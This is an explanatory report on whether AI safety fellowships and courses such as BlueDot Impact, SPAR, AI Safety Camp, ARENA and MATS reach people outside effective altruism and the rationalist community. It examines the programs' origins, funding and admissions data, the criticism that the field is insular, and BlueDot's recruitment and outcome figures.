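# Do AI safety fellowships and courses reach people outside effective altruism and the rationalist community?

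## The programs, where they came from, and what counts as reaching outsiders

AI safety is the effort to build and govern artificial intelligence so that it does not do serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. The field recruits many of its staff through short training programs. Some are free online courses, while others pay researchers to spend three months in Berkeley or London with a mentor from a leading AI company. Their organizers call this field-building, meaning work that increases the number and quality of people working on AI safety. The best-known programs include BlueDot Impact, SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), AI Safety Camp, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) and MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

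Several of the five programs grew out of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose the causes and careers that do the most good. Its early supporters gave much of their attention to malaria nets and deworming, and reducing risks from AI has since become one of its main causes. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and related blogs, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Many people belong to both communities, some belong to one and disown the other, and others call themselves "EA-adjacent". Here, "older networks" means both communities and their forums, student groups, conferences and shared offices. An outsider is a person who had no tie to the older networks before finding a program, though this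 is hard to check.

### The insularity charge

Critics say that AI safety draws on too small a circle of people. Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues made an academic version of this criticism in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the journal First Monday. They argue that communities interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They say "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices" hold it together, and they examine these practices in four areas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

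Their introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student at an American university who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, settles on a career in AI risk and takes a job building large language models. The student notices only then that one community has informed all of these decisions, and that it increasingly shapes what industry, academia and policy-makers think about AI. Because the student starts out as an outsider, the worry is about what happens to newcomers as well as who gets in. A program that recruited only outsiders could therefore still raise Ahmed's concern.

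She was blunter in conversation with Hendrix on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people from these circles at AI events, "a tightly clustered community", and wanted to know "how are people who are outside of it coming to it?" She said some came for money, giving the example of a computer science professor who used a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, to buy a semester free of teaching and never looked into the ideas behind it. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, also a guest, described a well-financed recruitment effort, "a funnel that pulls scientists and policy-oriented folks into a very specific ideology".

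Later papers largely take this description as given. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls AI safety "a dynamic, yet insular, community and ecosystem" that grew up mainly outside universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's direction as "heavily influenced" by EA. Drawing on Ahmed's work, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies a risk of intellectual monoculture, with close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a rather small group that has outsized influence on policy. *Whose Safety?* also follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the field's ideas back to eugenics. Counting applicants could not confirm or refute that claim about intellectual ancestry, but it could in principle test the claim that the community is closed to outsiders.

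Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* pays more attention to motive. In it, the independent researcher Alex Altair says he finds it easier to take on someone he already knows, because an applicant he has never met is "a random person from the internet" whom he has to vet from scratch. A field can stay closed this way without anyone wanting it to. There is a fair defence, which is that almost nobody else worked on the problem for close to a decade, so the people who did were bound to know one another, and many of them believe there is very little time left. Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is the EA-linked Coefficient Giving, accepts the point about speed but argues that ideas don't get proper scrutiny when "a small, homogeneous community" produces them.

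None of these critics counts who enters the training programs. Ahmed and colleagues did not include fellowships among the four sites they chose, and Ahmed dates the idea for the study to 2022, when the field was far smaller. Transformer itself reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. It seems unlikely that the same circle of friends could supply an increase that large. But these figures cover applicants rather than fellows, and EA's own recruiters may explain some of the growth, so data on who enters the programs is still needed.

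### Where the five programs came from

BlueDot Impact runs courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and became an organisation in 2022, when its first AI safety course had 400 participants. In 2024 it trained 3,500 people. *About us* does not mention effective altruism, but BlueDot Impact posted its founding announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The founders were the team behind two earlier courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks) and Alternative Protein Fundamentals. Meat substitutes are a long-standing interest of effective altruists who care about farmed animals, so the pairing suggests that the founders came from effective altruist circles. It doesn't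 show whether the 10,000 or so people who have taken the courses since did too.

The record is fuller for MATS, which started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It had money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommended three early grants totaling $195,000 and then a further $1,008,127 for the second cohort. One purpose of the second-cohort grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, was to "connect [the scholars] with the Berkeley alignment research community".

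Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, lists himself in his forum profile as organiser of the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, while he was writing a doctorate in physics. According to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, discovering effective altruism in those years redirected his career entirely. The biographies MATS publishes show that its current staff have mixed backgrounds. The head of the team that selects fellows previously worked as a community builder for AI safety and EA in Boston, and an operations generalist was president of Columbia University's EA group. Other staff include a woman who spent ten years as an American diplomat, a marine scientist who changed course after reading the forecast *AI 2027*, and a former data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team who came in through BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. These biographies cover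 staff rather than fellows, and include only what each person chose to mention.

Groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford first organised SPAR to match students around the world with research advisors (SPAR, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*). *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) later announced a new organisation that would run SPAR and a second program, for people who organise AI safety groups at universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central support body of the movement, had just spun off that second program. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, had been the Centre's AI Safety Group Support Lead, according to his own profile. SPAR's institutional link to EA is therefore through its present operator and its sister program, and how close the original campus groups were to EA is a separate question.

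AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the five. Its organiser Remmelt Ellen wrote up the first camp in June 2018, in a post that the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page still lists. The camp now takes place online. It invites people with some research experience to propose projects, and each project lead then picks a team. Members of the 2026 teams worked ten hours a week on 27 projects, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. ARENA, a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering, meets at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a center that Kidd co-founded and on whose board he sits. ARENA's call for applicants on the EA Forum lists MATS first among the places its alumni have gone. Participants move from one program to another, and the programs sometimes share buildings and board members.

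The programs also share donors. Transformer describes the funders of MATS and ARENA as "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors". The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, and mentions BlueDot among Coefficient's recipients. AI Safety Camp's funding is less secure. Its organisers wrote in Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that "Without private donors, we cannot continue this program", and in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* Ellen offered donors a one-to-one match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The source of the money matters for the field's independence, but it is weak evidence about participants, who may know as little about it as Ahmed's professors did.

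The table lists the terms on which each program accepts participants. The MATS stipend is the one offered to the Winter 2027 cohort, and the cohort size is from MATS's *Summer 2026*, its largest program to that date.

| Program | Began | Format and length | Pay and support | Latest size | Operator and main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 2022, from 2021 reading groups | Online courses in cohorts, with monthly starts since 2025 | Free to take; separate grants for career changes and new projects | Over 10,000 people in total | BlueDot Impact; Coefficient Giving among its donors |
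| SPAR | Fifth round by October 2024 | Remote, three months, 5–20 hours a week | SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 in research costs | 309 mentees in fall 2025; over 130 projects in spring 2026 | Kairos; no funder in its launch announcement |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | Online, three months, 10 hours a week | Up to $1,000 a project for tools and compute, in the plan for the 12th edition | 27 projects in 2026; 130 people on 26 projects in 2024 | Its own organisers; private donors, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
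| ARENA | Seventh round in January 2026 | In person in London, 4–5 weeks, full-time | Food, accommodation and travel | — | ARENA; EA-aligned donors |
| MATS | First grant in November 2021 | In person in Berkeley and London, 10–12 weeks, full-time; extension of 6–12 months | $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a compute budget | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | MATS Research; Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) from the start |

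The differences in that table affect who can apply. A person with a mortgage and a job can give SPAR five hours a week. For ARENA or MATS, the same person would have to leave home, or at least take time off work, though MATS pays a stipend and allows remote participation in exceptional cases.

### Five tests of outside reach

The founders' histories show where the programs started. To learn whether participants come from the same communities, we have to define "outsider", and we could use at least five criteria.

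1. Channel: how the person first heard of the program, whether from a LessWrong post, a friend in an EA group, a university mailing list or an advertisement.
2. Self-identification: whether the person calls themselves an effective altruist or a rationalist.
3. Prior engagement: whether the person had taken AI safety courses, done research in the field or held a job in it before applying.
4. Occupation and education: what the person does for a living, and what they studied.
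5. Ties formed afterwards: whether the person joins the older networks during or after the program.

Marta, an invented applicant, is finishing a doctorate in particle physics. She has read LessWrong for six years but has never posted, and she learns about MATS from a post there. She would not call herself an effective altruist, because she finds the movement preachy. She has never taken a course or done research in AI safety. MATS accepts her, and by the end of the program she shares a flat with two other fellows and has been to her first EA conference.

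Marta is an insider by channel but an outsider by self-identification. By prior engagement she is a complete newcomer, and by occupation she is far from the usual computer science graduate. Her later ties show that she has joined the older networks, whatever she was before. Only one of these results reflects her six years of reading, and only by luck. MATS (2026) advertised its Autumn fellowship on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, with links tagged to identify the list, and sent much the same advertisement to a list for computational linguists. If Marta had clicked on such a link, the tag would have marked her as a recruit from academia, even though her background would have been the same.

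Self-identification may also miss people who belong to the community without accepting the label. Ahmed recalls meeting people in EA-branded clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Such a person could honestly answer "no" when a survey asks whether they are an effective altruist. The label may also have lost some of its appeal since FTX collapsed. If so, a falling share of self-described effective altruists would partly reflect changing attitudes to the label.

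Programs most like to quote participants' occupations, but occupation is probably the least informative detail about their ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community. Kidd, for example, was a quantum physicist from Brisbane who also ran the local EA group. Ellen writes that AI Safety Camp widens the field's "geographic and demographic reach" by bringing in newcomers from law and hardware design and from places such as India. That may well be true, and worthwhile in itself, but effective altruism has lawyers and LessWrong has readers in India. Similarly, in its Winter 2027 call, MATS looks for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook", meaning researchers with no background in machine learning and policy people from fields like nuclear security. These people are outsiders to a discipline, and some will also be outsiders to the older networks, but the description doesn't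 show which.

Prior engagement can mislead in either direction as a measure of who is an outsider. It misses Marta's six years of reading, and it would count a nurse as an insider if she found BlueDot through a search engine, finished a course and then applied to SPAR, even though she may never have met an effective altruist. Prior engagement still matters for access, because a program that expects it favours people who already knew where to look. Kidd's early description of the ideal MATS applicant included knowledge equivalent to completing AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course BlueDot's founders ran. MATS's *Autumn 2026* states that prior AI safety experience is not required. That makes applicants without it eligible, but doesn't show what mentors reward.

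Ties formed afterwards are a different kind of evidence, because they concern what the program does to people rather than whom it finds. The two camps disagree most about these ties. Somebody who wants more AI safety researchers would count it as a success when a stranger arrives, makes friends in Berkeley and stays, whereas on Ahmed's account the epistemic community has absorbed one more person. Both could agree on these facts, but it is harder to establish whether the program caused the change, especially because *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs that includes all five, found none that had published a comparison group.

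The programs publish very uneven evidence on these tests. BlueDot gives totals and names some of its alumni's employers. SPAR's operator reports mentees and countries (309 people in 55 countries in fall 2025), but country doesn't show whether someone has ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community. AI Safety Camp gives examples of backgrounds and a list of outputs, and ARENA's call for applicants lists programs and employers its alumni moved on to. MATS says that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, one part of a larger analysis of MATS selection, adds employer types and what alumni believe they gained. In its survey, 32 respondents named research skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. The MATS figures come closest to testing for later ties, but working at a safety organisation doesn't make someone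 a member of the older networks, and the analysis notes that engaged alumni were the most likely to respond.

None of the five programs appears to have published the share of its participants who identify with effective altruism or with the rationalist community. The available evidence is impressionistic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who has donated to MATS, said that he did not know all the lore, then told Kidd that many past participants "come out of the Eliezer discourse", meaning the debates around Yudkowsky.

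## BlueDot Impact: large online courses as the first point of contact

BlueDot Impact is the largest of the five programs and probably the easiest for a stranger to join, because its courses are free, online and short enough to take alongside a job. BlueDot's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) provides some evidence on channel, the first of the five tests, by breaking down how people had heard of one of its courses. About 35% of those BlueDot accepted had come through the EA community or 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism. BlueDot has grown a good deal since then and appears to have published no newer breakdown.

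### From application to grant

Most people start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour introduction to where AI development is heading, what could go wrong and what might be done about it. Applicants say on a form when they are free, and BlueDot sorts those it accepts into groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, each group of about eight has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour Zoom discussion with a facilitator, either weekly for five weeks or daily for five days.

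Anyone can read the course materials online without applying, so applicants are competing for the other benefits, which BlueDot Impact described in April 2026 as a community of more than 8,000 people, one-to-one advice and programs such as grants. Graduates can take a specialised course, join a project sprint with weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert, or apply for funding. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact was offering rapid grants of up to $20,000 for projects and events, and career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field. The larger grants could matter a great deal to someone with a family and no savings, but BlueDot doesn't report how many recipients were new to AI safety.

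Most of the entry requirements below come from BlueDot Impact's summary of its courses. The rejection rates and the governance course's entry requirement come from its April 2026 blog posts.

| Course | Length | What BlueDot asks for | Share of applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | About 2 hours, self-paced | No prerequisites | — |
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Open to all backgrounds | More than half |
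| Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours | AGI Strategy or equivalent knowledge | About 75% |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Basic grasp of how developers train large language models | — |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | Coding experience; Technical AI Safety recommended first | — |
| Biosecurity | 30 hours | No biology background needed | — |

### What admission rewards

BlueDot Impact tells applicants to its AGI Strategy course, "We don't care about your CV. We care about what you'll do next." Its blog makes a slightly weaker claim, that BlueDot has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications and accepted people with modest titles who were already "taking action". Its examples of action are applying for roles, going to events, building things, writing, and talking to people in the field. None of these requires an applicant to be an effective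 altruist. Still, a student whose university has an AI safety group can do most of these things on campus, while a nurse in a small town would first have to find the events and the people. The governance course also requires applicants to have already begun engaging with the governance of frontier AI.

BlueDot also turns away applicants who are interested in algorithmic bias, fairness metrics or compliance with the EU's AI Act, and sends them elsewhere. It says most of the people it rejects from the governance course have applied to the wrong course rather than being bad candidates. This policy is reasonable for a course about AGI, but it probably excludes a good number of outsiders, because people who came to AI through ethics or corporate compliance are among the most likely to have no ties to the older networks.

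These judgments only partly predicted who would do well. For the March 2024 alignment course, a technical course on making AI systems do what people intend, BlueDot's reviewers rated each application from "strong no" to "strong yes", based mostly on three open questions. Jones, who worked at BlueDot, compared the ratings with what participants did. Facilitators singled out 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, against 5% of everyone else. The ratings were almost useless for predicting the other two measures. In the "strong yes" group, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the rest, and 28% missed at most one session, against 30%.

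Jones also checked some rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. A fifth of the participants he counted as strong had been rated only "neutral", which he attributed mainly to a vague "path to impact", an account of how the person's career would help. The phrase is common in effective altruism, and people who have spent time in the movement have practice at answering such questions. In interviews for BlueDot Impact's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, many participants said they had second-guessed what BlueDot was looking for. BlueDot has since made the questions clearer and added guidance, which should help newcomers most.

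### How many people, and which people

BlueDot Impact reports in its own history that it had 400 participants in 2022 and trained 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. The last figure is a running total, because BlueDot gives the same number for its whole existence. The others look annual and add up to 4,800 by the end of 2024, which fits the "over 5,000" in BlueDot's undated course summary, probably written in 2025.

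Other counts fit less well. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, which sets out plans for 2024, reports over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022, but the annual figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1,300. The BlueDot homepage from March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, lists "6,000+ alumni". That would mean about 1,200 new alumni in fifteen months, after 3,500 in the year before. The page may have been out of date. BlueDot has clearly grown a great deal, but these figures are too rough to give a growth rate for any single year.

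"Trained" also doesn't necessarily mean that a person finished the course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in March.

BlueDot mostly gives examples of its participants' occupations. Recent AGI Strategy cohorts have included teachers, lawyers, doctors, engineers and community organizers, but the proportions are unknown. BlueDot described the typical participant in its June 2024 alignment course as a working professional with several years' experience and a computing background, living in a rich English-speaking country. That course was technical, so the description may not hold for AGI Strategy. BlueDot had good practical reasons to favour professionals, who attended 7.6 sessions on average in March 2024, against 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for the few high-school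 students admitted as an experiment. Doctoral students produced high-quality projects most often (27%), and postdocs and professors least often (6%).

The preference for professionals may also widen BlueDot's reach. BlueDot stopped advertising to students partly because they already had other ways to learn about the subject, such as university groups, which are one of the main places where young people meet effective altruism. Professionals are less likely to come across these groups. The evidence on geography is less encouraging. Of the strong participants whose country Jones knew, 94% came from places with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. He suggested that education, free time and internet connections might explain the gap, and decided against using country in admissions because it seemed unfair.

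### How participants heard of the courses

The application form for the March 2024 course asked people where they had heard of it. Of those BlueDot accepted, Jones found that 60% had come on someone's recommendation:

- 20% from the EA community, broadly defined
- 20% from referrals he could not classify further
- 15% from 80,000 Hours, through its website or its career advisers
- 5% from MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Atlas Fellowship for teenagers and two producers of YouTube videos about AI risk, taken together.

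Another 8% found the course through a search engine. Jones doesn't give a similar breakdown for the remaining third or so, and he reports an acceptance rate for LessWrong readers but not their number.

The 35% from EA and 80,000 Hours is therefore an uncertain estimate of the share of insiders. The true share could be much higher, because a "generic" referral may be a tip from a friend in an EA group, and LessWrong readers would add to the total. It could also be somewhat lower, because 80,000 Hours publishes for a general audience and a person might have come across it only a week before applying. Still, the older networks were the largest identifiable source of participants in the breakdown, even though anyone with an internet connection could apply for the course.

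Personal recommendations accounted for about 51% of applications but 60% of acceptances, so an applicant with a recommendation was roughly 1.4 times as likely to get in as one without. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who came from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, and 14% of those from LinkedIn advertisements. Reviewers considered the source only if an applicant mentioned it in an answer. Jones thought that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they were "more likely to be aligned with our framing of working on AI safety".

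The projects suggest that favouritism towards people who talk the same way doesn't fully explain this. Thirty percent of the LessWrong group submitted high-quality projects, about twice the rate for the 80,000 Hours group and well above the rate for participants in general. Jones guesses that LessWrong users are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. BlueDot also judged projects partly on their direct relevance to AI safety, which would favour people who had read about it for years. Few Rational Animations viewers got in, but those who did had the best attendance of any group, with 45% missing at most one session, and some produced strong projects.

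### Advertising to strangers

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. In a post about a program for founders, it estimated that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argued that the world needs 100,000 by 2030. Fiftyfold growth seems hard to achieve through word of mouth alone, so BlueDot has an obvious reason to want other ways of reaching people.

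The first LinkedIn advertisements for the alignment course, in March 2024, did poorly. The acceptance rate was low, a third of the participants recruited this way dropped out, compared with 17% of participants overall, and none submitted a high-quality project or impressed a facilitator. The numbers were small, and the poor results may have been due to the advertisements as much as the audience. For the June course, BlueDot tried again with new designs and six target audiences, including machine-learning professionals, software engineers and technology workers open to changing jobs. Jones estimated early on that LinkedIn had done at least ten times better per dollar.

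The tests also hint at what attracts people from outside. BlueDot Impact's advertisements built around technical references cost $1.31 to $1.49 a click. Those about AI risks or malfunctions cost about the same among general technology workers, at $1.36 to $1.46, but $1.63 to $1.87 among machine-learning professionals. The people with the most relevant skills therefore seem to have found advertisements about danger less appealing than technical ones, although clicking on an advertisement doesn't mean someone will apply.

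BlueDot Impact said it wanted to reach people "outside of our existing network", and by August 2024 advertising had become a real source of participants. It received more than 1,100 applications for that month's governance course, and about 15% of the people it accepted had come through paid marketing. This is the best evidence that BlueDot can recruit beyond word of mouth, but advertisements can also reach people who already read LessWrong.

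A smaller effort in 2026 shows how much explanation a true newcomer may need. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes an appeal to laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety, written by a former Google employee who also works on EA projects in San Francisco. A BlueDot grant paid to run the post as an advertisement. It appeared on screens 118,000 times in twelve days and led to 27 requests for a call, but BlueDot could trace only about five course applications to it. The writer had expected callers who already knew the arguments and wanted career advice, but many needed an introduction to the field. Some who had worked in "trust and safety", which deals with abuse and harmful content on internet platforms, assumed AI safety was an extension of that job. The writer came to think it was hard to bring people to full conviction "without a longtermist/EA lens", though parenthood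 and books on AI had done so for some.

That experience also matters for BlueDot's admission rules, because a person who has just learned that the field exists will rarely have a specific plan for entering it. BlueDot recommends the two-hour introductory course to anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks. It is not known whether many people go on from that course to AGI Strategy.

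### Local groups, events and Context Week

BlueDot also reaches people through groups it doesn't run. In early 2024 it estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. A current example is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which runs on Monday evenings in November and December 2026 for 10 to 12 people, in English or French, with no background required. BlueDot supports some of this work with rapid grants. AI Safety Poland received $4,800 for meetups that drew hundreds of people, and dozens of them took a BlueDot course after the group referred them. A group in Buenos Aires received $4,200 to run the project sprint there. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, held with the Singapore AI Safety Hub, had 91 attendees.

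These events reach people in more places, but they may or may not reach new social circles, because a local AI safety group can consist of engineers who met at work or of the city's EA group under another name. BlueDot is aware that newcomers worry about fitting in. It promised to address the "am I EA-fluent enough" question in *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an online panel for people interested in operations and program management.

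BlueDot moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026 and has begun to put more into in-person meetings. Its *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September, some exploring AI safety and others already working in it. They read primary sources, debated assigned positions, talked one-to-one with people in the field and drafted memos about their careers. The venue was Lighthaven, which belongs to the organisation that runs LessWrong. A newcomer would therefore have spent four days among established people at one of the older networks' best-known meeting places. That is a good way to get a job, but it also illustrates Ahmed's worry. BlueDot does not say how many of the 24 were new or how it found them, and it describes the experiment as concluded.

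BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, has suggested more targeted recruitment. He is also a mentor at MATS, and in MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* he suggests that a fellow might work on persuading a "specific high-value group" to commit fully to AI safety, such as elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads or product managers at fast-growing start-ups. Such a campaign would seek people out for their abilities rather than wait for those interested in AI risk to apply. For now it is only a possible project for a MATS fellow, not BlueDot policy.

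### The 2022 cohort

The most detailed evidence on whether BlueDot changes careers comes from a course that began in January 2022, when its two organisers still worked for EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. The course received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Two years later, BlueDot Impact sent these people a survey and checked their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts. It estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. BlueDot reports the second figure as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

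Erwan then compared the 105 additional people's careers with the plans they had described in their applications. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least a tentative idea how. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, either because they planned to do something else or because they had made no plans. BlueDot believes most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course.

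So four-fifths of the increase came from people who were already heading into AI safety. The 20 people BlueDot may have redirected were about 6% of those it offered a place. The course could still be excellent value. At BlueDot's estimate of £440 a student, it cost around £150,000 in total, or £7,500 for each redirected person, assuming no value from speeding up the other 85.

However, the 20 were not necessarily outsiders. BlueDot classified people by their plans rather than their connections, so a long-standing effective altruist who had planned to work on pandemics would count as redirected. Insiders were probably the majority, because this was ten months before ChatGPT's release, when few outsiders planned to work on AI safety.

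The count has other weaknesses. It includes everyone who received an offer, and because BlueDot did not reliably track attendance that year, a person who skipped every session and later joined a safety team would count as a success. The judgment about what the 20 would otherwise have done is based on their old plans and their own survey answers. The field also grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and the news might have drawn some of the 20 in.

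These proportions may not hold for the thousands who have taken courses since. BlueDot now advertises, and the public hears about AI risk from newspapers and politicians as well as from forums, so more applicants probably arrive without ties to the older networks. BlueDot has also become much more selective. In 2022 it offered places to 76% of applicants, but it now offers them to fewer than half of those who apply to AGI Strategy, and it prefers people who have already started to act. Wider publicity should bring in more outsiders and stricter selection should admit fewer, but nobody has published a later cohort analysis that would show which has had the larger effect.

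### The 25% claim

BlueDot Impact's current headline claim, on its homepage, is much shorter: "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." BlueDot doesn't explain whether a graduate is somebody who attended most sessions, earned a certificate or merely enrolled, or whether an "impactful role" has to be a full-time job in AI safety. It might include a fellowship, a biosecurity post or a promotion at a ministry. A participant who already had such a role and moved to another might also count. BlueDot also doesn't give the number of people, list the cohorts or explain how it learned what graduates were doing, and the audit of 17 programs criticised it for these three omissions.

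A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. In an October 2026 interview listed on BlueDot Impact's blog, Erwan put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at "something like two to three thousand". Taken at face value, these figures would mean that BlueDot's graduates make up almost the entire field. More likely, the roles include many outside AI safety, the graduates are a much smaller group than the people trained, or the 25% comes from one particularly successful set of courses.

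The figure was also identical in March 2026, when the homepage listed 6,000 alumni. The success rate may have held steady while the program grew by two-thirds, but it seems at least as likely that BlueDot calculated it once and didn't update it.

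## SPAR and AI Safety Camp: part-time remote research for people who keep their jobs or studies

Someone who wants to try research after a BlueDot course can apply to SPAR or AI Safety Camp without moving or giving up a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares rejection letters from 20 organisations, sorts the field's programs into a grid with four stages of applicant readiness. It places SPAR and AI Safety Camp at the stage for people with "some context" who want a first research project, above BlueDot's introductory courses and below MATS. The writer had an AI model fill in the grid and calls the result "somewhat vibes based". Still, program staff seem to see a similar progression, since almost half of the rejection letters mentioned BlueDot.

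### Mentors and project leads choose

In SPAR, researchers propose projects and SPAR's staff decide which to accept. SPAR generally expects mentors to have at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and it wants a clear account of how an AI project would reduce catastrophic risks. Applicants then apply to particular projects. Each mentor writes the application questions and decides whom to accept, if anyone.

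Admission therefore depends on many people with different tastes. SPAR's mentors for Spring 2026 came from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, universities such as Harvard and Oxford, the American Enterprise Institute (a conservative think tank) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Some of these mentors probably read LessWrong daily and others never, so knowing the older networks may help a lot with one project and not at all with another.

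According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, many mentors look for a specific skill, such as data science, economics or technical writing, and may turn down a brilliant applicant who lacks it. A lawyer who has never met an effective altruist could therefore beat a well-connected student to a project that needs legal research. SPAR also says that many mentees have no research experience.

Other parts of SPAR's advice favour people who already know the field. It advises applicants to name papers that guide their interests and to explain how the results of an experiment would advance AI safety. It suggests that technical applicants work through ARENA's curriculum, and that policy applicants might start a blog using a method from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Anyone can do these things for free, but a newcomer who follows the advice will have spent weeks reading the field's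 literature before applying, and would then count as an insider if judged by prior engagement.

The odds also depend on how people apply. In Fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Mentors judge each application separately, so extra applications give a person more chances, although people who apply to more projects may also be keener or better qualified.

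Applicants also benefit from hearing about a round in its first week, because most mentors review applications as they arrive and popular projects fill up fast. Forum readers and members of campus groups are more likely to hear that early than someone who finds SPAR through a search engine.

At AI Safety Camp, project leads also pick their own teams. The organisers first help each lead turn an idea into a plan, then open applications for team members. For the 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, team members had to apply by 23 November.

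AI Safety Camp is less demanding than SPAR about who can lead a project. Its organisers say they don't compete with other programs for scarce mentors, and instead look for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later. This gives outsiders with their own ideas another way into the field, but it also means a team member may finish the camp without meeting anyone established in it.

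### Time, pay and location

Remote work removes some of the barriers that keep people out of programs in Berkeley or London. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions people who can't take part because they can't get a visa, live in the wrong place, or lack the money or time to travel. SPAR and the camp remove the first two barriers entirely. SPAR's 309 mentees in Fall 2025 were in 55 countries, but Kairos doesn't say how many were in each, so most could still have been in the United States and Britain.

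The programs also let people keep their income. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* invites everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. SPAR takes 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over a round, and AI Safety Camp takes ten hours a week, or about 130 hours in total. A person with a full-time job who spent 20 hours a week on SPAR would be working 60 hours a week until the project ended.

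SPAR doesn't pay for those hours. On an earlier version of its website, SPAR told mentees to assume they would receive no compensation, and *Mentor*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org's opportunities board, describes SPAR as a "volunteer research program". More recent pages mention money for computing costs and $7,000 in prizes for the best posters and talks, but no stipend. AI Safety Camp has tried to fund stipends. In Manifund's funding case for the 11th edition, the organisers said an extra $230,000 would safely cover stipends and support the work of more than 150 people, or roughly $1,500 each. They hoped to host 40 projects but ran 27, and their plan for the 12th edition mentions only tools and compute, not stipends.

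Unpaid work favours people with spare time and money, such as students whose parents support them. It probably also favours people who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, because somebody who is only curious has less reason to give up 130 hours. But a sceptical engineer who would never leave a job for MATS might give SPAR five hours a week. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

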